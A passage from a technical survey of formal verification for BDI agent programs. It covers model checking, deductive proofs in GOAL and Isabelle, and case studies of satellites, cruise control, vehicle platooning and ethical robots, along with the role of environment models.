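They do offer a quicker way to look for errors, which in the largest case replaces the full check with eleven smaller ones. Three of these each cover one robot alone through all its deliveries. The other eight cover the three robots together, making one delivery each, with one check for every combination of pick-up stations. All eleven took about 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full check. If any of them finds an error, the specification is faulty, but finding no errors does not prove that it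 is correct. For example, two robots might block each other only when one has begun its second delivery and the other is still on its first, a situation that none of the eleven checks includes.

### Encoding the rules of a language

Other researchers have focused on making the model match the agent language. *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) translates programs in the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), an extension of AgentSpeak, into *bigraphs*. A bigraph is a diagram whose objects can be nested and linked. For the warehouse robot, one region would contain beliefs such as `battery_low` and another the partly executed recharging plan. Rewriting rules change the diagram step by step. The rule for selecting a plan, for instance, matches an event that has an applicable plan and turns the plan's body into an intention.

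The BigraphER tool applies these rules in every possible way to produce the state graph. Archibald and colleagues proved that a finite sequence of rewriting steps reproduces each rule of CAN. Their encoding includes recovery from failed plans, which the AgentSpeak translators left out. But it assumes that no plan leads back to itself, which would exclude the repaired warehouse robot.

Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025), in *CAN-Verify*, argue that a checker tied to one interpreter can depart from the general rules of BDI languages. For example, GWENDOLEN always takes the first applicable plan, while the rules usually allow any of them. But checking the general rules can't reveal a bug in the interpreter that runs on the robot. Allowing every choice of plan also tends to increase the number of states, so the main benefit of checking the general rules is accuracy rather than speed. Xu and colleagues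 give no running times for CAN-Verify, though the tool lets users limit the number of states.

### The programmer's time

CAN-Verify is designed to reduce the work people must do to check a program. It automates every step from a CAN program to a PRISM result and includes ready-made checks, such as whether a task always succeeds. A programmer can also list several sets of starting beliefs in one file, and the tool covers them all without a separate run for each.

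For other properties, the programmer can write a sentence such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds", which the tool converts into temporal logic. The wording must match a template exactly, and the templates focus on what an agent eventually believes. The rule that the warehouse robot must never charge away from the dock doesn't fit these templates, so someone would probably have to write it in logic. Xu and colleagues report no trials with programmers, so it's unclear how much effort the templates save.

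Few measurements of human effort exist apart from Havelund and colleagues' figures for modelling the Remote Agent by hand. Automatic translation removes most of that modelling, but Yang and Holvoet report only computing time for vGOAL, not how long it took to write the warehouse specification or its properties. A team with a robot program in another language would also have to rewrite it in vGOAL before using the translator.

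If the AIL already supports the language, a team can use AJPF without rewriting the program, but must run it on a non-standard interpreter. Dennis and colleagues concede that the standard interpreters are often more efficient, easier to use and more up to date. Many are written in Java, so a team could try running one directly on Java PathFinder, but this would probably require substantial changes. For example, the interpreter would have to store every set in a standard order. Otherwise the checker could treat the same two beliefs, stored in a different order, as a new state and explore everything that follows it again.

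## Can an agent program be proved correct by deduction?

Dennis and colleagues verified that their search robot eventually visits every square of a 3 by 3 grid. A 4 by 4 grid needs a new and longer check, and no number of checks covers grids of every size, but a short argument can. Each time the robot moves on, the number of unchecked squares falls by one, and it can't fall below zero. So if the robot moves on whenever it sees no human and a square remains unchecked, it eventually finishes any finite grid.

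Deductive verification turns such arguments into formal proofs. It can cover data of unlimited size, any number of objects, and even every program in a language at once. Unlike a model checker, it requires its user to find the argument by identifying which quantity decreases, which facts stay true throughout, and what each action leaves unchanged.

### Goals that describe states

In AgentSpeak, a goal such as `!at_dock` ends when its plan ends, whether or not the robot is at the dock. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced the language GOAL, in which a goal describes a state for the agent to reach. The agent keeps the goal until it believes it has reached that state or the program explicitly drops the goal.

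A GOAL agent consists of beliefs, goals and a set of rules of the form *c* → do(*a*), which allow action *a* when condition *c* holds. The agent can't have a goal it believes it has already achieved. Each goal must be possible on its own, but two goals may conflict. For example, an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, since it could achieve one after the other.

The rules have no fixed order. De Boer and colleagues assume only *weak fairness*, which in their version means that the agent tries every rule infinitely often in an infinite run. Trying a rule whose condition is false changes nothing.

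### From single actions to whole runs

The basic statement in their logic is the Hoare triple, {φ} b {ψ}. It means that if φ holds before the agent tries rule b, then ψ holds afterwards. To prove {φ} *c* → do(*a*) {ψ}, a verifier considers two cases:

- If *c* holds, the action must produce ψ, so the verifier proves {φ ∧ *c*} *a* {ψ}.
- If *c* does not hold, nothing changes, so φ ∧ ¬*c* must already imply ψ.

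The programmer supplies axioms that state how each action changes the agent's beliefs (effect axioms) and which beliefs it leaves alone (frame axioms). The logic then works out what happens to the goals. Its main rule for this is

{**G** f} *a* {**B** f ∨ **G** f}

which means that after an action the agent either believes it has achieved f or still has f as a goal. The rule doesn't apply to actions that drop goals.

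Two theorems extend these triples to whole runs. The first concerns the property "φ unless ψ", which means that once φ is true, it stays true at least until ψ becomes true. This property holds exactly when {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ} holds for every rule b. If ψ is "false", then once φ is true, it stays true for the rest of the run. If φ also holds at the start, it is an *invariant*, which means it is true throughout every run.

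The second theorem concerns "φ ensures ψ", which adds that ψ eventually becomes true. A verifier can prove this by proving the same triples and finding at least one rule b for which {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}. Because of fairness, the agent must eventually try that rule, and φ will still hold then unless ψ has already come true. The verifier can chain several such steps to show that φ *leads to* a distant ψ.

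The verifier never has to examine individual runs. De Boer and colleagues point out that the number of runs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, while each step of the proof needs only about one triple per rule.

### A proof for a robot that moves a block

The following agent is a shortened version of one in Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*. It must fetch a block from a room and deliver it to a drop zone. Its only initial belief is `dropzone`, and its only goal is `collected`.

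| | Condition | Action | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | **B** dropzone ∧ ¬**B** holding ∧ **G** collected | go_room | adds room, removes dropzone |
| C2 | **B** room ∧ ¬**B** holding ∧ **G** collected | pick_up | adds holding |
| C3 | **B** room ∧ **B** holding ∧ **G** collected | go_dropzone | adds dropzone, removes room |
| C4 | **B** dropzone ∧ **B** holding ∧ **G** collected | put_down | adds collected, removes holding |

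The last column gives the effect axioms. Under the frame axioms, no action changes any other belief. We also assume the robot can perform each action whenever its condition holds.

**The invariant.** The agent never believes it is in both places: ¬(**B** dropzone ∧ **B** room). This is true at the start, when it believes only `dropzone`. Each rule preserves it:

1. `go_room` removes `dropzone`, so the agent can't believe both afterwards.
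2. `go_dropzone` removes `room`, with the same result.
3. `pick_up` and `put_down` leave both beliefs alone, by the frame axioms.
4. A rule whose condition is false changes nothing.

By the first theorem, the invariant holds in every state of every run.

**Progress.** The agent starts in C1, and we need to show that C1 leads to **B** collected.

1. At most one condition can hold at a time. Any two of them either disagree about `holding` or require different places, and the invariant rules out believing in both places. So in C1, trying any rule except the first leaves the agent in C1.
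2. In C1, the first rule makes the agent believe `room`. By the frame axioms, it still doesn't believe `holding` or `collected`. The rule for goals says that it must now either believe `collected` or have it as a goal, so it still has the goal. The agent is therefore in C2, and C1 ensures C2.
3. The same reasoning shows that C2 ensures C3 and that C3 ensures C4.
4. In C4, `put_down` adds the belief `collected`, and no other rule does anything. So C4 ensures **B** collected.

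Chaining the four steps proves the result. Without fairness, the result would not hold, because the agent could keep trying `put_down` in C1 forever and never move.

This agent passes through only five states, so a model checker could verify it almost immediately, but the proof is easier to extend. If someone adds a fifth rule that updates a display, the verifier only has to show that the new rule preserves the invariant and each of the four stages. The proof also shows exactly where it depends on the robot's reliability. If the gripper sometimes slips, `pick_up` no longer guarantees `holding`, and the step from C2 to C3 fails. Repairing the proof would require another assumption, such as that the gripper can't slip every time.

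### Having a computer check the proof

Proofs of this kind quickly become long. De Boer and colleagues' example is an agent that buys two books online, and its proof takes seven "ensures" steps. They discussed the first and left the rest to the reader.

A proof assistant removes the need to trust such omissions. Isabelle/HOL, for example, accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, can verify every step. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* encodes the GOAL framework in Isabelle/HOL, following the version in *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2007). The encoding takes about 2,400 lines. It includes proofs of the two theorems about runs and a proof that the logic's rules are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion about an agent.

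One rule shows why this is useful. In the 2002 manuscript, the rule is that a goal f persists under every action except drop(f). Read literally, this is false, because in the same manuscript drop(true) removes all goals, including f. Jensen's version of the rule excludes every drop action, and Isabelle has checked that it is sound.

Isabelle also guards against contradictory axioms. Suppose a programmer states that `put_down` removes the belief `holding` but also states, by mistake, that it leaves `holding` unchanged. No action could do both, and one could use the contradiction to prove that the robot achieves any goal. Jensen's framework therefore requires a proof that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all the axioms.

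Jensen then proved that a block-collecting agent with five actions eventually believes it has collected its block. The proof took another 1,100 lines, which is a lot for an agent with only one useful action in each state. Jensen describes such proofs as tedious and says Isabelle's automation isn't designed for them.

The verified agent is also some distance from one that runs. Jensen simplified the original GOAL code for the Isabelle example, and translated code into logic by a procedure that Isabelle does not check. The procedure needs a programmer to label which rules for handling percepts belong to which action. It also assumes that

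- no other agent acts in the environment
- every action has one certain outcome
- the agent knows the whole initial state
- actions take no time.

In the running program, the action `goTo` has no stated effect because the agent learns where it is from its percepts. In the logic, Jensen has to make arrival a guaranteed effect of `goTo`. The running agent would also discover a block's position on entering the room, but in the logic Jensen writes that position into the agent's initial beliefs.

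Rule order can also create a mismatch between the proof and the interpreter. The proof assumes that the agent tries every rule, but the GOAL interpreter normally takes the first rule that applies, which need not be fair. If a rule for updating a display came first and always applied, the robot would never move. Jensen's agent avoids this problem because its rules have mutually exclusive conditions.

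Language models could do some of the proof writing without anyone having to trust them, because the kernel would reject an invalid step. The kernel would still accept a false axiom about the gripper, provided the axioms were consistent. Mathematicians usually start from agreed axioms, but much of the work of verifying an agent is finding axioms that are true of a particular machine. A model's success at proving theorems in pure mathematics would therefore be limited evidence that it can verify agents.

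### When the execution strategy changes the theorem

GOAL's theorems hold for any fair order of execution. Some properties are true only under a particular order, and proving them requires a logic that can describe how the interpreter schedules plans.

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2007), in *A Logic of Agent Programs*, developed one for SimpleAPL, a fragment of the agent language 3APL. They based it on propositional dynamic logic, which puts programs inside formulas. The formula [p]φ means that φ holds after every run of program p that finishes, and ⟨p⟩φ means that it holds after at least one. A few rules break a program into its parts:

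- [p; q]φ is equivalent to [p][q]φ, where p; q means p followed by q.
- [p ∪ q]φ is equivalent to [p]φ ∧ [q]φ, where p ∪ q means a free choice between them.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two plans, `drive_dock; charge` and `drive_shelf; scan`, and that charging fills the battery only at the dock. If the robot finishes one plan before starting the other, there are two possible orders:

p = (drive_dock; charge; drive_shelf; scan) ∪ (drive_shelf; scan; drive_dock; charge)

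The rule for choice lets us consider the two orders separately. In both, the robot charges immediately after driving to the dock, so [p] full is true if we ignore the power it uses afterwards. If the robot may switch between its plans after any step, there are six orders. In two of them, it drives to the shelf after reaching the dock but before charging. If q is the choice among all six, [q] full is false, although ⟨q⟩ full is true. The plans are the same in p and q, so a theorem about the plans alone could not establish whether the battery ends up full.

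Alechina and colleagues translate each SimpleAPL program into an expression of the logic. They first did this for two example deliberation strategies. *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) extends the approach to a family of logics, with separate axioms for each strategy. The paper proves these logics sound and complete, so a formula has a proof exactly when it holds in all of the logic's models. It also proves that the models for each strategy match the way SimpleAPL programs execute under that strategy.

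An agent that revises its plans is harder to describe because the steps it will execute are not fixed in advance. *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) describes an extension with an explicit operator for having a plan, so that formulas can refer to the plan itself.

### Any number of objects

De Boer and colleagues use a propositional logic, in which each fact is a single symbol that is either true or false. A rule about "every book" is shorthand for a separate rule for each book, so a proof about two books doesn't cover three. Jensen says that deduction in this form resembles model checking in many ways, and that its advantages over finite models would appear only with a richer logic.

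The situation calculus is such a logic. It treats a situation as a history of actions and writes do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. One axiom can then describe how holding changes for every object x:

holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pick_up(x) ∨ (holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ put_down(x))

That is, the robot holds x after an action if it has just picked x up, or if it already held x and did not put it down. The axiom covers both what actions change and what they leave unchanged.

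If we also assume that the robot can pick something up only with an empty gripper, we can prove by induction on the history that it never holds two objects. It holds nothing at the start. Picking up an object takes it from none to one, and no other action adds an object. The proof doesn't depend on how many objects are in the warehouse.

ConGolog is a programming language built on this calculus, with loops, choices and concurrent processes. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque combined it with a theory of agents' knowledge and goals in their Cognitive Agents Specification Language (CASL), and used the proof assistant PVS to verify specifications. CASL uses the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, so a formula can state that one robot knows what another knows, which neither AJPF nor GOAL's logic can express. However, CASL specifications need not be executable, so showing that a robot's software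 meets a verified specification requires a separate argument.

### Every program in a language

Deduction can also support model checking. To check a system whose agents were written in different languages, AJPF had to rely on several interpreters at once, none of which had been proved to implement its language correctly.

In *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs*, Doan, Yao and colleagues (2014) translated each agent into a common language, meta-APL. Most agent languages leave the reasoning cycle to the interpreter, but a meta-APL program contains its own rules for choosing events, adopting plans and selecting intentions. A translator can therefore imitate Jason or 3APL by adding that language's selection rules to the program.

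Doan and colleagues proved that every Jason program and every 3APL program is *weakly bisimilar* to its translation. This means that each can match the other step by step, with the same external actions and the same observable beliefs and intentions, though the number of internal steps may differ. A Jason robot might take three internal steps before driving to the dock and its translation might take seven, but an observer who sees only the driving and the beliefs could not tell them apart.

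The proof matches each reasoning cycle of the original program with one cycle of the translation. A Jason cycle involves at most three choices (an event, a plan and an intention), and the translation involves the same ones, so each cycle has a counterpart with the same outcome. Testing could not establish this for all programs, because there are infinitely many.

They then used Maude, a tool with its own model checker, to verify a version of the two cleaning robots in which the searcher was written in Jason and the incinerator in 3APL. All six properties they checked held, and one took about six minutes to check, compared with nine hours for AJPF on a similar system.

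The theorem covers the translation into meta-APL, but not the roughly 300 lines that define meta-APL's rules in Maude. It applies to the published definitions of Jason and 3APL, not to the interpreters that run on a robot.

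## What can be proved by separating a robot's decisions from its control?

Jensen's proof that a robot delivers its block assumes that driving to a room always succeeds. Whether it does depends on motors, wheels and floors, which follow physics rather than rules about beliefs. One approach models the decisions and the physics together. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues instead split the robot's software, verify the part that makes decisions, and leave the physics to methods designed for it. This lets them check the real agent code, but the resulting theorems cover only the agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions.

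### Modelling decisions and physics together

The standard combined model is the *hybrid automaton*. It has a finite set of modes, each with equations for quantities that change continuously. In the warehouse robot's driving mode, for example, the battery charge might fall by one percentage point a minute. The robot can stay in a mode only while that mode's invariant holds, such as the charge being at least 20%. Jump conditions set the next mode's starting values.

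To check such a model, a tool calculates the range of values each quantity can reach in each mode. The range in the charging mode depends on how much charge the robot can have when it enters that mode, so the tool has to explore the driving mode first. Dennis and colleagues point out that verifiers therefore usually have to treat the whole system as a unit, which also makes results hard to reuse after a change.

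Complex decisions can make a hybrid automaton much larger. The most common tools handle *linear* hybrid automata, whose conditions can only be lists of linear inequalities that must all hold, so a single logical inference may require a series of modes with identical physics. If the robot's next move depends on ten yes-or-no beliefs, the driving mode could need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Modellers often avoid this by replacing the decision procedure with a free choice among all its possible outcomes, but the tool may then report a collision caused by a choice the real program would never make. Someone must also show that the automaton matches the software it models.

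### An engine for each job

Dennis and colleagues' satellite software has four parts. The *physical engine* contains ordinary feedback controllers, which read the sensors and operate the thrusters. The *continuous engine* does calculations, such as finding a path to a given position. The *reasoning engine* is a BDI agent written in GWENDOLEN. The *abstraction engine* connects the agent to the other two engines by turning sensor data into beliefs and the agent's requests into commands.

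Each thruster has two fuel lines. If the first line bursts, the parts interact as follows.

1. The pressure in the thruster's output line falls below 1. The abstraction engine adds the belief `broken(x)`.
2. The agent selects a plan for this event and asks for a change of fuel line.
3. The abstraction engine sets the valves, records that the thruster now uses its second line, waits, and removes `broken(x)`.
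4. If the pressure is still low at the next reading, the abstraction engine adds `broken(x)` again.

A pressure can take infinitely many values, but the agent never receives the value itself and typically learns only whether the pressure has crossed a threshold. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that this makes exhaustive checking feasible.

### From events to beliefs

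The separation changes the safety claim from

□ ¬bad

to

□ **B** ¬bad

Dennis and colleagues read the second formula as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Taken literally, it is slightly stronger. It requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, so an agent with no belief either way would violate it. In their case studies, they mostly check more specific properties, such as that a car accelerates only if it believes this is safe. Liveness claims change in the same way, from ◇ good to ◇ **B** good.

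Neither safety claim implies the other. A robot with a faulty alarm may believe it is in danger throughout a safe run, and one with a blocked sensor may believe it is safe when it is in danger. To infer that the robot is safe from its belief that it is safe, a verifier needs a further premise, such as □(**B** safe → safe). Checking the agent does not guarantee that this premise is true, that the robot's actions have their intended effects, or that they happen soon enough.

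The method for recovering some of this has five steps:

1. Write the agent and describe its inputs and outputs.
2. Model-check the agent in an over-approximation of its environment, usually one that can deliver any combination of inputs.
3. Add assumptions about the environment as explicit logical statements, and derive further properties from them.
4. If the agent changes, return to step 1. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, revise step 3.
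5. For several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The search robot shows how step 3 works. AJPF had established that the robot either believes it sees a human or eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they share a square, it believes it is at a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays still. An automatic theorem prover then derived that the robot eventually finds the human in the 3 by 3 grid. If the human can move, the proof fails because the two might never be in the same square.

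Stating the assumptions also lets a reader question them. The second one is false during every move, because the program records the new position before it starts the motors. A more careful version would be that the robot reaches the recorded square before it next reads its sensors.

Step 5 applies when a second robot lifts the rubble. One check shows that the searcher sends a message if it finds a human, and another shows that the lifter frees the human if it receives the message. Assuming messages arrive, these two results imply that if the searcher finds a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free, so no tool has to explore the joint states of both robots.

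### Satellites in formation

The satellite study is a harder test, because Dennis and colleagues originally wrote the code without verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so it must handle many faults alone. The satellites in the study had to move into formation and cope with a broken fuel line.

Dennis and colleagues could read off every belief the abstraction engine might give the agent from the engine's code. There were four kinds: the satellite is close to a position, a thruster is broken, a thruster is using a certain fuel line, and a plan for reaching a position is ready. To check the agent, they replaced the rest of the satellite with a small program that offered a new combination of these beliefs after each of the agent's actions, and AJPF explored every combination. The first four theorems were about one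 satellite that had to move to the middle of a line.

| Assumptions | Conclusion | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for plans succeed, and so does carrying them out | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| Carrying out plans succeeds | The agent eventually believes it is in position, or never believes it has a plan | None | 33 | 10 s |
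| Planning succeeds | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| As in the first row, and changing fuel lines repairs thruster x, whose faults never force an abort | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

With failures in three thrusters, the number of states rose about 500-fold and the time rose almost as much, mostly because there were more possible inputs. Without failures, the environment program could supply or withhold two beliefs after each action, which gives four combinations. With failures, there were eight such beliefs and 256 combinations.

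The largest check also proved less than the smallest. Its conclusion holds for any run in which the agent believes a thruster is broken, even if the satellite then drifts away. The check in the last row has a more useful conclusion, but it covers faults in only one thruster. Dennis and colleagues could not extend it to all three thrusters because the extra assumptions made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

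The study's most persuasive result is a set of errors in the agent's plans. The team had already run the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that introduced hardware faults, and on physical satellites in a laboratory, where they could push a satellite off course by hand. AJPF still found situations for which the agent lacked a suitable plan. In one, another thruster was reported broken after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. Like the Remote Agent's deadlock, these cases depend on timing that tests are unlikely to produce. The team added plans to cover them.

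Dennis and colleagues then checked a leader agent much like the four-satellite program in their two-stage tests. Assuming again that each satellite eventually confirms its position, they proved that the leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line. This check used 1,381 states and took 18 minutes. A separate check showed that a satellite sends its confirmation only if it believes it is in its assigned position. Proving that the line really exists also requires a proof that these beliefs are accurate. The checks of the satellite group did not cover thruster failures, corrupted messages or malicious agents.

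### Adding a proof about physics

Dennis and colleagues' cruise control study combines a check of the agent with a proof about moving cars. Loos, Platzer and Nistor produced that proof in 2011 with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for *hybrid programs*, which mix ordinary program steps with differential equations. Dennis and colleagues say the proof starts with two cars in one lane and extends to any number of cars and lanes.

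In the two-car case, the car in front can accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The car behind can brake, or stay still if it has already stopped. It can choose any other acceleration only if a condition called Safe holds. We can derive Safe from the worst case, in which the car behind starts at position x_f with speed v_f, accelerates at the maximum rate A for the whole reaction time ε, then brakes at the lowest guaranteed rate b.

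1. During the reaction time it travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v_f + Aε.
2. It then needs (v_f + Aε)²/2b to stop.
3. The leading car, at position x_l and speed v_l, brakes at the maximum rate B and stops after v_l²/2B.

The follower must stop behind the leader, which after rearranging gives

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

This calculation compares only the stopping points. The KeYmaera proof shows that the cars do not collide at any moment, provided the controller keeps to its three options.

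A hybrid program would be a cumbersome way to write a controller with goals and traffic rules, so Dennis and colleagues wrote one in GWENDOLEN. The agent tries to reach the speed limit, gives way to the driver's own actions, and brakes if it stops believing it is safe. AJPF verified that

□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

A second version of the agent follows British rules on overtaking. AJPF verified that the agent changes lane only if it believes the move is safe. The check covered inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

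One proof establishes what any safe controller must do, and the other shows that this agent does part of it. The hybrid program also requires the car to brake when Safe is false and to react within ε. The agent has a plan for braking, but the properties that Dennis and colleagues report for it cover only accelerating and changing lanes. AJPF does not measure time, so it cannot check that the agent reacts within ε.

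The agent's theorem also holds no matter how the rest of the system calculates `safe`. Dennis and colleagues print the condition for `safe` without the term εv_f, which is probably a copying error. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second. The full condition requires a gap of about 79 metres, while the printed one requires only about 57. AJPF would give the same result for both, since it only checks that the agent obeys the value of `safe`.

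### Which tool proved which part of a platoon?

In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically at short distances. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the procedures for joining and leaving. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader's permission, and the leader tells another vehicle to make room. Once the joining vehicle receives the leader's agreement, its driver changes lane. The agent then switches on automatic speed control and, when the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering.

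These requirements involve decisions, timing and several vehicles at once. AJPF can't measure time, and it would have taken too long to explore every message between the vehicles. Kamali and colleagues therefore also used Uppaal, a model checker for *timed automata*, which are finite automata with clocks.

| Part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One follower's decisions | AJPF on the real agent code, about 12 hours | For example, the agent never starts a lane change if it never believes it has the leader's agreement |
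| Timing and coordination of a leader and three followers | Uppaal on a hand-built model, under 3 seconds | For example, a vehicle that joins takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Speed and steering control | No formal proof | Trials in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers |

Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that justifies combining the first two rows. It relies on two features of their requirements. They can check each agent alone because no property concerns what one agent believes about another's beliefs, and they can check belief and timing separately because no property mixes them, as "within five seconds the agent believes it has finished" would. They also assume that the agents' own computing time is negligible.

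The theorem also assumes that the simplified agents in the Uppaal model behave outwardly like the real ones. Kamali and colleagues wrote the simplified agents by hand, then extracted formulas describing their behaviour and checked those on the agent code. This is useful evidence of a match, but weaker than they would get by generating the model automatically, which they left for future work.

AJPF's limits also restricted what the agent could do. A real platoon is most at risk when communication is slow, and it needs procedures for staying safe during delays and for breaking up when a delay is too long. Adding these procedures made the program so large that AJPF could no longer verify any property, so the verified agent did not include them.

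The original study did not model the space that vehicles need to change lane. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller for this. Each vehicle has a *reservation*, which covers its own length and its braking distance. Before changing lane, it makes a *claim* on the space beside it, much like a turn signal. If the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation, the vehicle can turn it into a reservation and occupy both lanes while it moves across. Two overlapping reservations count as unsafe.

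An earlier proof had covered this use of space, and the agent program needed only minor changes, so the new work was mainly about timing. Adding a controller can't introduce a new unsafe behaviour, because it only restricts what the vehicles can do. But it could leave them stuck, so Kamali and colleagues also had to prove that the new system can't deadlock.

### Choosing between bad outcomes

Two smaller studies apply the method to decisions in which every option may do harm. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues programmed a simulated driverless taxi that moves on a grid with fixed obstacles, each of which would do low, moderate or high damage to the taxi. They used AJPF to verify that when a crash is unavoidable, the agent steers towards a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise towards a moderate one if possible. This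 would be a poor requirement for a real car, which could meet it by hitting a pedestrian because that would do the car the least damage.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot with a *consequence engine*, which simulates each available action and keeps those with the least harmful outcomes. People take priority over the robot, and falling into a hole counts as worse than a collision. On a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle, two simulated people could walk towards the hole, and the robot could try to intercept them. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its own target. It could not verify that both people always stay out of the hole, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person it would need to reach.

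The researchers could still verify the ranking. The engine selects an action that it believes will let a person fall only if it believes every alternative would too. This is a sensible requirement for the decision procedure, but it depends on the simulation correctly predicting the results of each action.

### Can a verified robot still crash?

Fisher and colleagues accept that a robot with false beliefs could satisfy every one of these theorems and still drive into a wall. They reply that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can prove with certainty what effects an action will have. They also compare the agent to a person. We consider people to have acted safely if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option. They call an agent "innocent" if it causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, but not if it knew of the danger and went ahead.

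If a verified car accelerates into another, and the tools and the interpreter were sound, investigators can rule out that the agent accelerated without the belief `safe` and concentrate on the sensors, the abstraction engine and the brakes. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) divides trustworthiness into whether a robot works reliably and whether it is trying to help us. Theorems about a robot's choices are mainly evidence that it is trying to help.

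The comparison with people is weaker as a defence of safety, because we also blame drivers for what they failed to notice, such as a car they would have seen if they had looked. An agent that ignores clear signs of a broken sensor would still count as innocent under the definition above. Verifiers could partly fix this by also checking how the agent handles its evidence, for example that it stops whenever two distance sensors disagree.

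The wording of a property matters for the same reason. The cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes `safe`, so if its sensors stop reporting and the old belief is withdrawn, it stops accelerating. An agent that accelerates unless it believes `unsafe` would keep accelerating. Neither rule protects against a sensor that wrongly reports a clear road.

The compositional reply, which combines the agent's theorem with a separate proof that its beliefs are accurate, is therefore the more important one. In the cruise control example, KeYmaera supplies the proof about motion, but someone must still show that the measured positions and speeds are close enough to the true ones. This is difficult, but it is a narrower problem than verifying the whole car, and engineers can work on it without redoing the proof about decisions.

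### Use outside the laboratory

The architecture is still influential among researchers. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell wrote a design for robots in hazardous environments in 2022 and posted it online in June 2026. It gives executive decisions to a BDI agent and limits machine learning to narrower functions such as classifying images. Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. All the rover's information passes through or is copied to the part that makes decisions, so that this part can explain its choices. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. The design has yet to be implemented, so it shows what researchers recommend more than what operators use. Luckcuck and colleagues' earlier principles for such robots, which had co-authors from the UK's nuclear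 regulator, call for autonomous components to be as transparent and verifiable as possible.

Evidence about industrial use is harder to find, because companies rarely publish how their systems are built. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fisher said he had only anecdotal information. From talking to aerospace and automotive engineers, he thought that designs with a separate module for high-level decisions were becoming more common, often without the name "agent". Such a module makes this kind of verification possible, but systems that have one may not have been verified.

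Fisher also said that verifying very large agents was likely to be infeasible, so he aimed to keep the agent as small as possible. In his approach, lower-level modules handle route planning and similar tasks, and the agent only chooses among the plans they produce. This keeps verification manageable, but leaves more of the robot's behaviour to modules that the verification does not cover.

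## How accurate must the model of the environment be?

Even a small agent can take a long time to check, because the checker has to supply everything the agent might perceive. An agent with ten yes-or-no percepts can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations each time it reads its sensors. Three readings give 1,024³, or about a billion, possible sequences. A checker merges sequences that leave the program in the same state, so it rarely explores them all, but the number it must explore still grows steeply.

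*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of environment model. An *unstructured* model allows any combination of percepts at any reading. A *structured* model leaves out combinations that the developer believes won't occur, such as a driver pressing the brake and the accelerator together.

If a property holds in an unstructured model, it doesn't depend on how the world behaves. The drawbacks are a larger search and false alarms. In an unstructured model of the warehouse, an aisle could stay blocked forever, so the checker would report that the repaired robot may never dock, even if staff clear every aisle within the hour. A structured model reduces both problems, but the proof doesn't cover combinations of percepts that the model leaves out. Suppose a cruise control program crashes when it receives both pedal percepts at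 once. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, a check that leaves out this combination succeeds, but the real system crashes the first time a driver presses both pedals.

How accurate the model must be depends on the property being verified. A verifier can try to prove, for every possible sequence of percepts, that a warehouse robot never charges its battery away from the dock, without assuming anything about how warehouses work. Proving that the robot eventually docks requires at least the assumption that somebody clears blocked aisles.

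Even an unstructured model requires the developer to choose which percepts to include and when they can change. In the cruise control study, percepts change only when the agent acts or sleeps. A real sensor could also report a change while the agent is choosing a plan, but the model omits that case.

### Finding the possible percepts

As in the satellite study, a verifier can read the possible percepts off the abstraction engine's code. The engine changes them with two commands, `assert_belief` and `remove_belief`, so it is enough to find every use of the first. The warehouse robot's engine might contain these lines:

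```
if charge < 20: assert_belief(battery_low)
else:           remove_belief(battery_low)
if charge < 5:  assert_belief(battery_critical)
else:           remove_belief(battery_critical)
```

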